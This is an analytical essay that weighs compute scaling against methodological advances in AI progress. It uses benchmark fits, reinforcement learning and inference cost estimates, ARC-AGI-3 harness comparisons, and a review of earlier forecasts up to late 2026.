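GPT-5's final training run was smaller than its predecessor's, but the experiments behind it were larger, so OpenAI probably used more compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's gains seem to come from better methods, but OpenAI may have needed the extra compute to find them. The comparison shows that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model, but not that a company with less compute could have built GPT-5.

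xAI's Grok 4 supports the first of these conclusions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It scores 146.9 on the index, between the two. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improvements in methods that its rivals had found through experiments.

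### Separating compute from methods

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the two contributions across the whole industry. No single benchmark covers enough years, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. They therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In the fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

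The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If k is known, b is whatever capability the compute doesn't explain. But k is hard to estimate from the leading models, because developers used more compute and better methods at the same time. Suppose compute grows exactly fourfold a year and capability rises by 0.55. Several values of k then fit the history equally well (the figures are arithmetic from the formula):

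| Assumed k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly cut in the compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 4-fold |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 25-fold |

Compute and methods contributed equally in the first row, while methods contributed more than twice as much as compute in the second. To settle the matter, a researcher needs models that use the same methods with different amounts of compute, or different methods with the same amount of compute. More data of the same kind would not be enough.

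Meta's Llama models come close to this because Meta trained each generation in several sizes using the same training method. Ho and colleagues obtained a k of 0.18 from the first generation, 0.20 from the second and 0.12 from Llama 3.1. At the average of about 0.17, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range is from no fall to 50-fold. If training compute had stopped growing, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year on the central estimate, a little over half of the actual gain. The full range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so methods account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the actual gain.

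Epoch AI's index shows why Llama 3.1 is a poor basis for measuring the effect of compute. The 70-billion-parameter version used about nine times the compute of the 8-billion version and scores 10 points more. The 405-billion version used about six times the compute of the 70-billion version but scores only 3.5 points more. A straight line through these three points gives a low slope k, which makes methods look more important. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

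The calculation also depends on what counts as a method. Training recipes include the data, so better data counts as a better method. F covers only training compute, so when a reasoning model scores higher because it runs for longer before answering, the calculation attributes that gain to methods too, though a defender of scaling could fairly attribute it to compute. The formula also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which is doubtful for some of the most important methods.

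### Reinforcement learning and inference: method or scale?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new method for language models when OpenAI introduced o1. Since then, developers have mostly used more of it. Amodei describes this as "a new type of scaling" added to the training process. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Amodei and objects that reinforcement learning differs too much from pretraining for past experience to carry over. Ord estimates that it supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, because the scores come so rarely.

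Credit for reasoning models is hard to divide between the method and the compute because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test. Letting it write 30 times as much raises the score only to 22%, because it can't make good use of the extra length. Reinforcement learning alone raises it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 70%. Of that 50-point gain, compute gets credit for 2 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, and either order is valid.

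These numbers are invented, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) describes the same pattern in two versions of Claude Sonnet. When both versions reasoned at the same length, reinforcement learning gave the newer one a small but noticeable advantage. Most of its improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which the older version could not have done productively.

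Ord then estimates the returns from the charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase adds a roughly constant number of points, and reinforcement learning adds about half as many as inference, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

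These poor returns didn't matter at first, because reinforcement learning used little of the total compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the gain between successive GPT generations would take a millionfold increase, which for a model like Grok 4 would require five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025 he expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before scaling reinforcement learning became too expensive. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which uses more compute for every answer.

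Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning often brings better returns than more reinforcement learning, and that the new abilities mostly come with longer outputs. It disagrees about how long the high costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cost about a third as much even at its higher price per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained on the outputs of large ones do better on tests than elsewhere.

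Epoch AI also considers Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning limited. He estimated slopes from a few points on charts that lacked absolute numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was cheap. In one experiment at much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

The two arguments about cost concern different questions. A company trying to be the first to reach some ability has to pay the high initial price that Ord describes, while a customer who can wait a year pays much less. On reinforcement learning, Epoch AI partly concedes the doubters' point in its reply, because if the returns to scale are poor until someone improves the algorithm, continued scaling depends on new methods.

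Ord's forecast is still hard to assess. The leading score on the capabilities index rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so progress did not slow, which is consistent with the one or two jumps he allowed for. However, he also wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled, and the sharp fall in the loss of OpenAI's base models in 2026 suggests that gains from pretraining have returned, through more compute, better methods or both. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so people who attribute recent gains to scale and people who attribute them to new methods can both cite the model as support.

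### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The ARC-AGI-3 results raise a further question about what to credit, because the same model can get very different scores. The benchmark puts a model in small games without instructions. It must work out the rules and the goal and then reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level as

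(human moves / model's moves)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes that it chose to write down. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning and compresses older material when the conversation gets long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, OpenAI ran its own version with these two features:

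| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both of Astra's scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's are from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and may not be strictly comparable, since they imply a fivefold gain while OpenAI claims a threefold one in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses, so the comparison overstates how much Astra improved on Sol.

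In both columns, Astra scores far higher than Sol, so the harness doesn't explain its lead. Across each row, keeping the reasoning raises the model's score a great deal. It also made Astra's run cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so the extra 37 points did not come from spending more compute on the test. On this benchmark, remembering earlier conclusions helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which is higher than its best result in the standard harness.

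Astra's lower score may also make its performance look worse than it was. The formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human reference would score about 63%. Astra may have solved nearly all the games in the standard harness but used extra moves to rediscover what it had forgotten.

The adapter differs from software that contains a solution. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software built for the test. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair score for the system OpenAI sells, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize had expected the best ideas from such software to end up in the models, as happened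 with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

A high score may also reflect practice on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5, the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used. No comparable private result is available for Astra.

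### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions with dates are a better test of each side than explanations after the fact. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the ARC-AGI-3 trend and concluded, half in jest, that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. The best score had just gone from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for Sol in about three months. Together with the forecasts already mentioned, the results up to December 2026 are:

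| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubters, 2024: language models will go on doing poorly at unfamiliar puzzles | 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for Opus 5 in July 2026 | Wrong for this kind of puzzle |
| METR's trend, early 2025: the time horizon doubles every seven months, reaching four to five hours by April 2026 | About 17 hours | Much too low |
| Epoch AI, September 2025: GPT-6 will probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI has not published the figure | Unknown |
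| Ho and colleagues, November 2025: a steady trend, which implies a 16-hour horizon around June 2026 | Reached by April | Slightly low |
| Ord, November 2025: one or two more jumps from cheap reinforcement learning | No slowdown so far | Too early |
| Alberto, July 2026: ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year | 62.7% or 99.9% in September | Right with one harness |

The dates in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the published trends. The 17-hour figure, which Globaïa gives from METR's chart, is just beyond the range that METR considers reliable. METR's tests are too short for the newest models, so the time horizon can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring.

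FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, followed a similar course. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier opened in July 2025. That November, Ho and colleagues rated the hardest benchmarks as far beyond any existing model, though they warned that their method probably exaggerated the difficulty of new tests. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. The test's developers had corrected many problems in between, but the rise was too large for the corrections to explain much of it.

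People who extended trends did better than people who expected a plateau, and they usually erred by forecasting too little progress. But they were not right for the reason many of them gave. Ho and colleagues show that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the next year's results, and every model that beat the record after that October was a reasoning model. Without a new method, progress might have continued at the older trend of 6 points a year, and the forecasts would have been too high. Doubters correctly thought that pretraining needed new methods to supplement it, but those methods arrived sooner than they expected.

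### What has improved less

METR's 17-hour figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate. By LeCun's formula, which assumes that errors occur at a constant rate during a task, a model with a 17-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 5.5 hours at 80% and only 15 minutes at 99%. The formula ignores a model's ability to repair its mistakes, but it shows how a model can finish some very long tasks and remain unreliable on short ones. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear measures of success.

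Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI research is much harder in practice than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. On his reading, OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research have stayed flat while benchmark scores have risen. He calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. Research tasks also differ so much that a flat average could hide progress on some of them.

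METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. As Globaïa summarises it, METR estimates that the pace of progress at the company has about doubled, but adds that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. A laboratory could move twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on people and growing compute to keep progressing.

Learning after deployment has improved the least, or at any rate nobody has measured much improvement. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra turned its observations into compact rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the games. This is learning, but it happens within one game and stays in the model's context, so Astra won't be better at the job next month unless it can consult a record or OpenAI trains it again. The harness results suggest that good records can help a lot, but they come from short games and don't show whether records would be enough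 for a six-month job.

### The three senses of "scaling alone"

The evidence counts against scaling alone, if that means more pretraining with nothing else changed. GPT-4.5 showed that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but most of the acceleration came from reasoning models, and GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run. Nobody has shown that a pretraining run thousands of times larger would fail to produce AGI, but no company seems likely to try one without the newer methods, so this version of the scaling hypothesis is now mainly of historical interest.

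In the broader sense, scaling means using more compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference with today's methods. The evidence for it is favourable in mathematics and programming but inconclusive elsewhere. OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, but developers never held their methods fixed while they scaled up. Even if they had, most of the tests have answers that a program can check, so the results would not show whether scaling works for other kinds of tasks. If AGI is defined to require lasting learning, there is almost no favourable evidence yet.

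Scaling has the best record in its broadest sense, which includes ordinary improvements in methods. Under the existing research programme, METR's time horizon has grown faster than the trend-based forecasts in the table, and the extrapolation for ARC-AGI-3 was correct for one of the two harnesses. But this progress supports scaling in the broad sense only if reinforcement learning for reasoning was an ordinary improvement. A list of ordinary improvements written in August 2024 would probably have left it out, and the same progress would then count against scaling alone.
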